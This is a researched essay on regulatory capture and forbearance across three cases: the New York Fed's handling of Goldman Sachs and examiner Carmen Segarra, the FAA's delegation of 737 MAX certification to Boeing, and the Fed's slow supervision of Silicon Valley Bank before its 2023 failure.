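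Lack of legal power is a good explanation for why the team did not try to stop the deal, which Spanish regulators had approved, but not for why it gave up on the clause and the money-laundering checks, either of which might have given it that power. After the meeting with Goldman, one examiner worried that the team had pushed too hard and might discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future. The worry had some basis, because although Goldman had to answer the team's questions, the team could not have asked about a deal it had never heard of. Still, the team had asked very little of Goldman at the meeting, and an examiner who considers even that excessive will rarely think it is a good time to be firm.

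### The dispute over Goldman's conflicts policy

Segarra's main task was to find out whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, as Federal Reserve guidance recommended. Goldman had recently advised the energy company El Paso on its sale to Kinder Morgan while owning a $4 billion stake in Kinder Morgan.

Goldman executives told Segarra that the firm had no single policy on conflicts of interest. Truthout's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra’s Finding on Goldman*, which reprints a ProPublica investigation, reports that two of Goldman's six divisions had policies dating only from December 2011, and that a third division's was unfinished. Bankers were supposed to refer any possible conflict to a central group, but the firm gave them no definition of a conflict. Morgan Stanley's global policy included a definition and 20 examples. In the spring of 2012, Segarra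 presented her conclusion to specialists stationed at other large banks. She and another examiner who was there said the group agreed with her.

In May, Silva told Segarra that Goldman did have a policy, in the code of conduct on its website. The code covered employees' personal investments but not conflicts arising from the firm's own deals, and two compliance experts told ProPublica that it fell short of the guidance. In a recorded meeting, Silva asked why they couldn't say that Goldman had "basic pieces of a policy" and had to improve it dramatically. Segarra refused to change her conclusion, but said her superiors could overrule her after she had submitted it. About a week later, on 23 May, Silva dismissed her. He said the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability not to "substitute [her] own judgment for everyone else's".

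Silva would still have told Goldman to make large improvements, so the two disagreed more about the severity of the finding than about whether to act. Segarra seems to have been right about the guidance, and Silva had a point that a firm with some written rules on conflicts does not lack a policy altogether. The sensible course was to accept her offer and overrule her in writing, leaving a record of the disagreement for others to judge.

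### The lawsuit and the New York Fed's reply

Segarra sued the New York Fed and three supervisors in October 2013, under a law protecting whistleblowers at banking agencies. A district court dismissed the case in April 2014. In *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y.* (2015), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed that the law did not cover the supervisors, because it applies to individuals only if they perform services for the FDIC. A companion order, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015), upheld the dismissal of her claim against the New York Fed. The courts never held a trial on why she lost her job, so their rulings are not much evidence against her account.

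The New York Fed (2014) said publicly that it had dismissed Carmen Segarra "entirely on performance grounds". It pointed out that she had worked there for less than seven months, had never been an examiner before and had demanded $7 million to settle. It added that senior members of the team had taken her concerns about Goldman seriously and reported them to their superiors. The recordings give some support to complaints about her manner, since she interrupted people and could be blunt. But her manager, Johnathon Kim, told her that he wasn't questioning her knowledge or her assessments. He asked her to sound less conclusive, and to say "definitely" only when there was a consensus. Beim had criticised this reliance on consensus three years earlier. If reaching agreement was part of the job, as Kim's advice implies, it is hard to separate her performance from her refusal to change the finding.

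Dudley told the Senate in November 2014 that a national body, the Operating Committee, had reviewed Segarra's finding and rejected it. The committee had about 20 members from across the Federal Reserve, five of them from the New York Fed. In *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, Dudley (2014) described the committee as a safeguard against capture because it prevents any one person or regional bank from deciding an important matter alone.

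The specialists from other banks sided with Segarra and the committee sided with Silva, though neither group had ties to Goldman. Capture would be a more convincing explanation if both had sided with Segarra. The specialists, however, had heard mainly her side. The committee did not hear from her, and the New York Fed would not say whether its members had seen her evidence. If they relied on Silva's summary, their agreement with him is weak evidence that he was right.

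### How far the cases support Kwak's argument

Many financial questions are too complicated for officials to settle on the evidence alone. According to James Kwak's theory of cultural capture, officials then rely partly on who is making the argument, so identity, status and relationships affect their decisions. Kwak uses this theory to explain why American regulators before 2008 so readily accepted the industry's view of new financial products. His evidence is circumstantial, because officials who had come to trust markets by studying economics would have made the same decisions.

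Washington Mutual is a poor test of the theory. The Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* criticized regulators for treating banks as "constituents". The word suggests that the regulators identified with the banks, but an agency that depended on fees from them might have used it too.

The evidence from the New York Fed is better and mainly concerns relationships. Beim thought examiners deferred to banks partly because people naturally want to get along with those they see every day. Segarra's account is consistent with this. She said the examiners who had followed Goldman's business reviewed the firm's compliance more favorably than she did and disputed her notes of what its executives had said.

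There is less sign that identity or status played a part. Silva told his team how disappointed he had been in 2008, when Goldman's executives at first refused to help rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers, and said "they weren't thinking as Americans", which doesn't sound like admiration. Segarra was Goldman's toughest examiner, yet she had applied for jobs there at least three times, according to both her and the firm. Her case also fits poorly with Beim's theory about jobs. Beim suggested that the prospect of private employment must have been in the back of Silva's mind, because Silva left in 2013 for GE Capital, a lender that the New York Fed later supervised, but that move can't show what Silva was thinking a year earlier.

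Kwak's theory also leaves out deference to superiors, which was much of what held these examiners back. Silva complained that after he called the Santander deal fraudulent, people at the New York Fed stopped taking him seriously. An examiner who expects that reaction has a reason to go easy on a bank, even without liking or respecting anyone there.

Silva may also have had a public-spirited motive. He had been in the room during the worst days of 2008, and told his team that he never wanted to get close to that moment again. Segarra's lawsuit alleged that he feared Goldman would "explode" if customers learned that it had no proper conflict-of-interest policy. The alleged fear resembles Morrison and White's argument for concealing a bank's weakness to prevent a run, but it is a poor reason to soften a confidential finding that customers would never see.

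### Later protections and reviews

In his testimony, Dudley listed several changes meant to keep examiners independent. Examiners spent more time at headquarters, moved to another bank after three to five years, and took part in more horizontal reviews. Managers also assessed them on their willingness to share their views. He added that since 2009 the Federal Reserve had taken 36 public enforcement actions against institutions under the New York Fed, with $1.2 billion in fines. A thoroughly captured supervisor would probably not have done that, although the figures exclude any problems that examiners chose not to pursue.

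Supervision staff still found it difficult to speak up. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2016) investigated why staff at the regional Reserve Banks kept their views to themselves. Some feared retaliation in their performance reviews, and some believed speaking up would change nothing. Staff also felt they had to be completely confident in a view before voicing it, which resembles the advice Kim had given Segarra.

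In 2017, GAO concluded that the Federal Reserve had policies to protect its supervisors' independence but needed to carry them out better. In 2019, GAO found that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks and also keeps examiners inside the largest ones, could do more to address the risk of capture.

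## Boeing employees certifying for the FAA: the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft, leaves most of its checks on Boeing's planes to Boeing's own employees, whereas the examiners at Washington Mutual and Goldman Sachs worked for the supervisor. These employees did most of the certification work on the 737 MAX, a passenger jet that entered service in May 2017. Two of the jets crashed, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Before the first crash, the FAA did not understand the flight control software that contributed to both. After it, FAA staff estimated that 15 more crashes might follow without a fix, but the agency let the planes keep flying.

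### How Boeing's staff act for the FAA

The FAA must approve an aircraft's design, the way the manufacturer builds it, and each finished plane. The law allows the agency to delegate the checks behind these approvals to qualified people in the industry, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. Aviation authorities in other countries also delegate. The FAA delegates because its staff is limited and a manufacturer's engineers know their product better than visiting officials can. In principle, it delegates familiar, low-risk items and keeps those that are new or critical to safety.

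Much of the public evidence on how this worked at Boeing comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but many of its findings rest on Boeing's own emails, minutes and presentations, which are hard to dismiss as partisan.

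The FAA used to appoint individual engineers as its representatives, and each had a regular contact at the agency. Under a system created in 2005 and fully introduced by 2009, the FAA authorises the company as a whole, and Boeing chooses, manages and pays the delegates. Their questions for the FAA go through Boeing managers and advisers. The FAA received fewer inquiries from individual delegates, as it had wanted, but it also heard less about their worries. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and the engineer believed this check no longer existed.

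In the office that oversaw Boeing, 42 FAA employees were responsible for about 1,500 delegates, or roughly 36 each. Only 23 were engineers, and they also had their own certification work. Other official reviews counted 45 or 47 employees. An international panel that reviewed the MAX's certification for the FAA found two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with little experience of this work.

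### How MCAS got through certification

The MAX updated a 1960s design, and Boeing wanted it quickly to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The MAX's larger engines, mounted in a different position, made the plane less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the plane's nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS took its readings from only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the plane meets the air. If that sensor failed, the software could force the nose down even when the plane was flying normally.

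Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX without simulator training, but a new flight control system put that plan at risk. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million a plane if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four delegates, Boeing employees who represented the FAA, knew about the test, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Boeing maintained that it had no duty to share the result. In June 2013 its staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an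 addition to "speed trim", a system the 737 already had. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A delegate agreed to the plan.

The label mattered because the FAA concentrated on what was new and relied on the manufacturer to point it out. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) describes an audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, which found that the agency paid little attention to MCAS because Boeing did not identify it as significant. The safety assessment Boeing submitted also left out key assumptions about how pilots would react.

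Meanwhile the FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification tasks to Boeing employees, from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. The agency initially kept the safety documents that covered MCAS for its own review, but later delegated those too.

In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS, which it had designed for extreme manoeuvres, to lower speeds within normal flight and let it move the stabiliser further. It did this to meet the FAA's requirements for the plane's behaviour near a stall, but did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if something failed. Within hours of approving the change, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed learned of the change only after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

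The FAA's test pilots did know about the change when they flew the MAX that summer, and Boeing mentioned it in briefings but played down its importance. But the FAA's offices communicated badly with one another, and the people who most needed to understand MCAS did not. In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a pilot during a test flight, a delegate raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings. Colleagues at Boeing dismissed the concerns, and the delegate did not take them to the FAA. Both crashes later involved false readings and repeated activation.

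The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March 2017 and required only about two hours of computer-based training for pilots of older 737s. Its failure up to this point was that it had set up its oversight so that it would notice very little unless Boeing's staff chose to speak. This was not forbearance over MCAS, because forbearance requires knowing about a problem, and officials had not noticed this one.

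### What the FAA knew between the crashes

On Lion Air flight 610, a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The sensor had also triggered MCAS on the plane's previous flight, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain of that flight did not record this in the maintenance log.

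Within days the FAA issued an emergency directive for MAX pilots. FAA staff had mentioned MCAS in a draft and then deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after several had asked about it.

In December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix to MCAS there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the MAX fleet, with over 2,900 deaths. The agency let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software, and said repeatedly that it lacked the data to justify grounding them. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over 30 years, there would be one every two years, or about a one in five chance of a crash in any five months. The near-term risk was probably well below that, because Boeing had delivered only a small part of the eventual fleet and pilots had now been warned. Still, even a one in fifty chance would have been very high for modern aviation, since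 American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018.

The FAA's engineers were only starting to understand MCAS when they put detailed questions to Boeing at meetings in early January 2019, almost 20 months after the MAX had entered service. They then wrote a report concluding that an independent reviewer could not have worked out from Boeing's safety assessment how MCAS operated. According to Gates, managers were still reviewing this report when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people, after false readings had triggered MCAS four times. The managers never finalised it because they "considered it overtaken by events". The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

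Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told House investigators that he was not familiar with the details of the December estimate and could not recall any conversation with Boeing about the MAX between the two crashes. In emails from January 2019, he and a senior Boeing executive arranged a phone call about Lion Air, though it is unclear whether they spoke.

Letting the MAX keep flying was clearly forbearance. The FAA knew that the software was dangerous and had the power to ground the fleet, but waited for Boeing to repair it. Why it waited is less clear. If Bahrami's account is accurate, an estimate of 2,900 deaths made little impression on the official most responsible for safety, which suggests disorganisation as much as favour towards Boeing. Grounding the MAX would also have meant admitting, less than two years after certifying it, that the FAA had not understood the plane,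 and this probably influenced the decision. Boot and Thakor describe the same self-protection in their model of bank supervisors.

### Pressure on delegates and on the FAA's own engineers

Boeing surveyed its delegates in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of those who answered, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Two executives who had run the MAX programme told investigators they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem. The percentages don't measure how often pressure changed a decision. But Boeing had no reason to exaggerate the problem, and employees answering their employer's questions may well have understated it.

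In December 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 cases, mostly about its failure to correct known problems. The FAA's investigations had found that some delegates were representing Boeing's interests instead of the agency's, and the settlement barred the two people at the top of the delegation unit from advocating for the company. Yet by November 2016 the FAA had delegated most of the certification tasks on the MAX. That delegation may be the most serious lapse before the crashes, because it did not depend on anything Boeing had concealed.

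The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) concluded in its 2021 audit that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that delegates were independent enough. It also documented cases of managers pushing delegates to approve work "without sufficient time to perform a review".

The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), also by Democratic staff, draws on seven named engineers and managers from the FAA, Boeing and the engine maker GE. One of them, Richard Kucera, had to test GE's engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass. His case suggests that the problem came from delegation itself and was not unique to Boeing. People who contact Congress with complaints are not a fair sample of delegates, but the FAA's own Boeing office was investigating undue pressure there in 2021, more than two years after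 the crashes.

FAA staff faced pressure as well. The House committee found that managers had overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the larger 787. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the FAA's certification service thought external pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee wrote that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". Only a quarter of the staff who received the survey answered it, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply.

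The two overruled decisions are better evidence of capture than the survey, since the engineers and their managers presumably had the same facts. But two cases are few for an agency that makes so many decisions, and managers sometimes have good reasons to overrule specialists. The House committee went further and blamed the FAA's weak oversight on regulatory capture. Ignorance and a shortage of engineers explain most of what happened in the certification of MCAS. Capture more plausibly explains why the FAA kept expanding delegation after learning that delegates were taking Boeing's side, though Congress had also been encouraging the expansion.

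### Congress's push for more delegation

In 2012 Congress ordered the FAA to work with the industry on problems in its certification process. The agency set up a committee co-chaired by Bahrami and a Boeing employee who worked on the company's delegation programme. Following the committee's advice, the FAA set out to improve and expand delegation. In 2015, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, the FAA and the industry adopted plans and targets that prioritised efficiency through delegation. In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which became law just before the Lion Air crash, Congress told the FAA to create an office to improve the delegation programme's performance and make decisions about it more consistent.

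In February 2017, unions representing FAA staff warned that a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in overseeing certification by 60 percent, and that audits were unlikely to catch an unsafe design once it had been approved. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but MCAS soon bore out their warning about audits. The reorganisation took effect in July 2017, too late to have influenced the MAX's certification.

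Congress's political pressure to delegate certification work was more respectable than the five senators' intervention for Lincoln Savings, because Congress was setting a general policy in public and slow certification costs manufacturers and airlines money. But an FAA manager who wanted to take work back from Boeing would have gone against the wishes of both Congress and the agency's leaders.

### Whether the process or the people failed

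The Inspector General's 2021 audit found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in old aircraft models, and its engineers did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House committee also acknowledged that the delegates' silence did not always break a rule. It argued that if an aircraft model can comply with the regulations and still have two crashes in five months, the regulations must be at fault.

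This finding clears individual officials of ignoring the rules, but it is a much weaker defence of Boeing. The process relied on the manufacturer to say what was significant, and Boeing's staff chose their description of MCAS to attract less scrutiny. The finding is also only a limited defence of the FAA, which itself decided to stop reviewing the MCAS safety documents. Because the finding concerns certification, it does not justify keeping the MAX in service after December 2018.

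The best defence of delegation is that no regulator could do this work alone. To replace 1,500 delegates, the FAA would have to hire hundreds of engineers whom Boeing and its competitors also want, and those engineers would know less about each plane than the people who designed it. The safety record partly supports this defence, because the FAA delegated heavily throughout the years when flying in the United States became very safe. However, many of the planes in service then were designed before company-wide delegation began. The FAA certified two Boeing jets under that system, the 787 and the MAX, and later grounded both.

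The 787's lithium-ion batteries caught fire in 2013. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the Senate committee's staff that a colleague had warned managers before certification that the battery had no fireproof enclosure. After the fires, the FAA required a steel box. The agency evidently had some people, though not many, who could spot a danger that Boeing had accepted.

The argument for delegation justifies handing over routine work, but not 79 of 91 tasks, and not letting the company choose and manage the delegates. A few engineers could have questioned why MCAS relied on one sensor, provided they knew how much MCAS could do, and the international panel thought FAA specialists would probably have seen the danger if they had been fully informed. Outsiders who depend on company staff to point out what matters, as evaluators at AI companies do, need some of those staff to be free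 to speak.

### The reform law of 2020 and the door plug failure

In December 2020 Congress changed course and passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each delegate individually and assign its own safety advisers to communicate with delegates directly. These requirements restore part of the older system. The FAA also may not delegate work on a safety-critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond to that feature. The law also protects whistleblowers at manufacturers and their suppliers.

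The FAA was slow to carry out the law. It missed the September 2021 deadline for reviewing whether it had enough engineers. The law gave it 30 days to start work on a rule requiring manufacturers to adopt safety management systems (formal procedures for finding and reducing risks), but it didn't publish the final rule until April 2024. Manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply. The Department of Transportation OIG lists two of the 14 recommendations in the 2021 audit as still open. One is to update the rule for certifying new versions of old models, which had allowed the MAX to meet some outdated standards.

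On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The plane had been delivered two months earlier, and the fault lay in how Boeing built it, not in the design. The FAA temporarily grounded similar jets for inspection and limited Boeing to building 38 MAX planes a month.

In November 2019, the FAA took back the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for all MAX jets. These certificates confirm that a finished plane is safe to fly. The FAA's own inspectors were responsible for this step when Boeing delivered the Alaska Airlines plane, so delegation does not explain how the plane passed. Faults introduced earlier in assembly can be hard to see by the final check.

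The FAA's inspections during assembly were also weak, according to the Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). Over three years, inspectors carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers, when FAA policy required only 54. But they largely chose what to examine, and tended to choose what they already knew. They seldom inspected outside the first shift on weekdays, although Boeing did some tasks only at other times. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, and the FAA kept no full record of which ones its inspectors had looked at. The inspectors also didn't request Boeing's data on where in its 787 assembly plant workers most often had to redo work, which would have helped them decide where to look.

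The Inspector General also found that the FAA was slow to resolve complaints of undue pressure and did not make Boeing describe them in enough detail. FAA managers had started the process of expanding the delegates' functions without knowing about ongoing investigations into such complaints. The agency had no criteria for deciding when Boeing should get back the authority it had lost.

### Boeing regains its authority over finished planes

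The FAA has nevertheless restored that authority in stages.

| From | Who issues airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX | Who issues them for the 787 |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2019 | Boeing | Boeing |
| November 2019 | FAA | Boeing |
| February 2022 | FAA | FAA |
| 29 September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA, in alternating weeks | Boeing and the FAA, in alternating weeks |
| 20 July 2026 | Boeing | Boeing |

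In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegation programme for three years from 1 June. In its September statement, the FAA (2025) said that sharing the work of issuing certificates with Boeing would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and look for trends in quality. That is a reasonable use of their time, given what the Inspector General had found and that the final check had achieved little with the Alaska Airlines plane.

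The FAA (2026) based the full return in July on eight months of data, in which it found comparable production quality whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. The comparison was fair in one respect, because the two alternated weeks and the same factories built both sets of planes. But Boeing's delegates knew the FAA was comparing their results with its own, and they may be less careful now that the trial is over. Similar results could also mean both groups were missing the same faults. The FAA's announcement gives no figures and mentions no standard that Boeing had to meet before the return. Boeing is also building faster. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA has gradually raised the monthly limit on MAX production to 47.

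As Airways noted in its report on the decision, these certificates cover individual planes, not their designs. The FAA appears to have become stricter about designs. On 3 August 2026 the FAA (2026) certified the MAX-7, a new version of the jet, after almost a decade of review. It performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' likely responses, subjects it had left largely to Boeing on the original MAX. It also required changes to the flight control software and the crew alerts. But few aircraft were watched as closely as the MAX-7, and the FAA may not give a less notorious plane the same attention. Boeing's delegation comes up for renewal in mid-2028.

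## Silicon Valley Bank: problems found but not acted on, 2019–2023

The Federal Reserve (the Fed) knew a lot about the weaknesses of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), whereas the FAA certified the 737 MAX without understanding the software that contributed to two crashes. SVB, a Californian bank that served technology companies, had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed on 10 March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. Its supervisors had spent more than seven months drafting an enforcement agreement and had not finished it. Official reviews agree that the supervisors acted too slowly, but the reason is still disputed, and in 2026 the Fed hired an outside firm to investigate again.

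### How the bank failed

Technology companies raised a lot of money while interest rates were very low, and many deposited it at SVB. The bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021. It put most of the new deposits into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, bonds that paid the old, low rates lost value, as the thrifts' mortgages had in 1981. Customers also began to withdraw money as the technology sector slowed.

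A bank can survive such losses by holding the bonds until they mature, but only if its depositors stay. At SVB, 94 percent of deposits were uninsured. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after, for a total of about 85 percent of all deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008.

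Insolvent thrifts stayed open for years because insured depositors had no reason to leave, but SVB's supervisors could not count on having that much time. According to the Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026), the unrealised losses on SVB's bonds exceeded its capital. The bank's official capital figures excluded most of these losses, so the rules that force supervisors to act when capital is low did not apply.

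### What supervisors recorded, and when

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised SVB on behalf of the Fed's Board of Governors, alongside California's state regulator. The Fed's review of its own supervision, published seven weeks after the failure, gives an unusually detailed timeline in its *Executive Summary* and supporting chapters.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | The hours scheduled for supervising SVB fell by more than 40 percent while the bank grew. |
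| February 2021 | SVB moved from the Fed's programme for regional banks to the one for large banks. |
| May 2021 | Supervisors rated SVB's liquidity (its ability to find cash when customers want it) "strong", the best grade. |
| November 2021 | A new team issued six findings on liquidity. |
| May 2022 | The team issued three urgent findings, on the board of directors, risk management and internal audit. |
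| August 2022 | Supervisors downgraded SVB for the first time since at least 2017. |
| November 2022 | They issued their first finding on interest-rate risk. |
| December 2022 | The team warned senior officials that customers had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. |
| February 2023 | Fed staff named SVB in a briefing to the Board as a bank with significant risks. |
| 10 March 2023 | SVB failed with the enforcement agreement still in draft. |

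The Fed assigns banks to supervisory programmes by size, and SVB moved to a new one when its assets passed $100 billion. Until then, about eight people had supervised it. Nobody had planned the handover, so the San Francisco Fed did not ask for a team of 20 until after the move. According to the supervision chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, supervisors had not stepped up their work as SVB approached the threshold, partly because policymakers and senior officials worried about applying large-bank standards too early.

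The old team finished its yearly ratings before handing over, and in July 2021 rated SVB's parent company satisfactory in every category. Four months later the new team found basic faults in how the bank managed its liquidity. That autumn it considered rating SVB's governance "deficient", but decided with Board staff and other San Francisco staff that it lacked the evidence, since the previous team had called the bank satisfactory so recently. Board staff let the new team postpone the ratings by six months.

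When supervisors downgraded SVB, they lowered its governance rating but left its liquidity rating at satisfactory, although they had told the bank that its liquidity practices were below their expectations. From July 2022, the bank repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could withstand heavy withdrawals, and it responded partly by adopting easier assumptions. Failing the test broke a Fed regulation and should have led to an urgent finding, but supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as an operational matter.

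Interest-rate risk got even less attention. SVB had broken its own long-term limits on this risk on and off since 2017. Examiners noticed deficiencies in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but only gave the bank advice about them until November 2022. SVB had been predicting that higher rates would increase its income, and withdrew that prediction in October 2022. Supervisors then planned to lower the relevant rating, but the bank failed before they did.

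The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* lists the review's four conclusions:

1. SVB's directors and managers failed to manage its risks.
2. Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew.
3. When supervisors did find weaknesses, they did not do enough to make SVB fix them quickly.
4. The Board's response to a 2018 law, together with a shift in supervisory policy, lowered standards, complicated the rules and made supervisors less assertive.

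Supervisors showed forbearance on governance and liquidity, where they understood many of the weaknesses and still waited to act. They largely misjudged the interest-rate risk, which was an error rather than forbearance.

### Consensus and the burden of proof

The San Francisco Fed officially had the power to set SVB's ratings, but in practice it sought the agreement of Federal Reserve Board staff, who also had to approve any enforcement action against a bank of this size. Board staff graded San Francisco's supervision every year, which gave San Francisco a reason to defer to them. In 2022 Board staff could have demanded faster action on SVB, but they rated San Francisco's large-bank programme "strong" and praised the SVB team's ability.

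The unfinished agreement was a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action. The San Francisco Fed, the California regulator, and the Federal Reserve Board's supervisors and lawyers all had a say in the text. They delayed it further while considering whether to include the results of upcoming examinations. Supervisors also seem to have put off a stronger message on liquidity until after a horizontal review planned for 2023. Waiting for the next examination can justify delaying indefinitely, because there is always another one coming.

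Fed staff told the reviewers that their leaders' expectations had changed from about 2018, and that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, meet a higher standard of proof and show that they had followed due process. No written policy required this, but staff began collecting more evidence before they acted, and sometimes did not act. In 2021 they told SVB to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

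A higher burden of proof can delay action, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that examiners see a 20 percent chance that a bank is dangerously run, and that an examination is three times as likely to go badly at a dangerous bank as at a sound one. One bad examination raises the chance of danger to 43 percent, a second to 69 percent and a third to 87 percent. Examiners who may act once danger is more likely than not can do so after two bad examinations, while those who must be 80 percent sure have to wait for a third.

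A recent good rating makes this worse. If it lowers the examiners' starting estimate to 5 percent, they need four bad examinations to be 80 percent sure. With one examination every six months, the higher standard and the good rating together add a year.

An examiner's hunch is a poor basis for a downgrade, which can strip a bank of its legal status as "well managed". But how much proof to require depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In the earlier example of a supervisor who waits too long, acting is better for society once the chance of disaster exceeds 25 percent. Requiring near-certainty makes sense only if acting wrongly does at least about as much harm as a bank failure, and a mistaken confidential rating seems unlikely to do that much.

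### Whether this was capture

The Fed found no evidence of unethical behaviour by its supervisors. It was judging its own staff, so this doesn't settle the matter, but the rest of the record is mostly consistent with the finding. Supervisors issued 54 findings to SVB from 2019 onwards, which examiners who wanted to please the bank would be unlikely to do.

The contrast between the two teams is the best evidence of bias toward the bank, but the old team's lack of time and experience explains it better than cultural capture does. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was SVB's parent company), examiners began telling the bank about weak governance in 2018 but kept rating its management satisfactory. The new team took a harsher view within months. Such a difference can be a sign of cultural capture. But the old team was small, and its examiners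 generally came from a pool that handled smaller banks. It also spent fewer hours on SVB as the bank grew, which reduced the contact that cultural capture depends on.

SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, was a director of the San Francisco Fed until the day the bank failed. Directors of the regional Feds take no part in supervision, so his seat is weak evidence that SVB captured its supervisors. Industry influence is easier to see in the law. Becker asked Congress in 2015 to ease the rules for banks of about SVB's size, and Congress did so in 2018. Supervisors who then became more cautious about taking action were responding to political pressure from elected politicians and their own superiors rather than being captured by SVB.

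After 2021 the new team deferred mainly to Board staff and to its colleagues' earlier rating, and there is little sign that it deferred to the bank. Examiners probably also held back to protect themselves, as they did in the other banking cases, because anyone who acted early would have had to defend that decision to several offices.

### Process, the 2018 law and interest rates

GAO published a preliminary account on the same day as the Fed's review (RegReport, *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). GAO also criticised supervisors for not escalating their concerns in time. The Fed's Inspector General broadly agreed that September, finding that supervision had not kept up with SVB's growth, that the Board and the San Francisco Fed had handled the handover badly, and that examiners should have looked closely at the risk from rising rates (Federal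 Reserve OIG, 2023).

However, Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents the largest banks, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors had been "plenty assertive", but about compliance processes and minor risks. The published list of open findings partly supports him. Thirteen of the 31 findings concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity. Only one concerned interest-rate risk, and even that was about how SVB modelled the risk. EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026) reports that supervisors never ordered the bank to change its bond holdings.

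Still, six findings concerned liquidity, and three others concerned failures by the board, risk managers and internal auditors to do their jobs. Such findings are about process, but poor process was part of the danger at SVB, where managers did not properly alert the full board to the liquidity problems until November 2022. Newell's members also have an interest in receiving fewer findings.

The 2018 law raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion, but let the Board apply them to banks with at least $100 billion. The Board used this discretion in 2019 but eased the standards for banks like SVB. The Fed calculated that under the old rules SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and 17 percent short in February 2023. It conceded that SVB might have adjusted its business to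 stay outside those rules, and that stricter standards might not have saved the bank.

The change in supervision is a stronger argument against the law. To match the new thresholds, the Board also raised the asset size at which a bank was assigned a large-bank supervisory team from $50 billion to $100 billion. The Board estimated that this delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. A full team assigned in 2018 would have been in place before the bank tripled in size.

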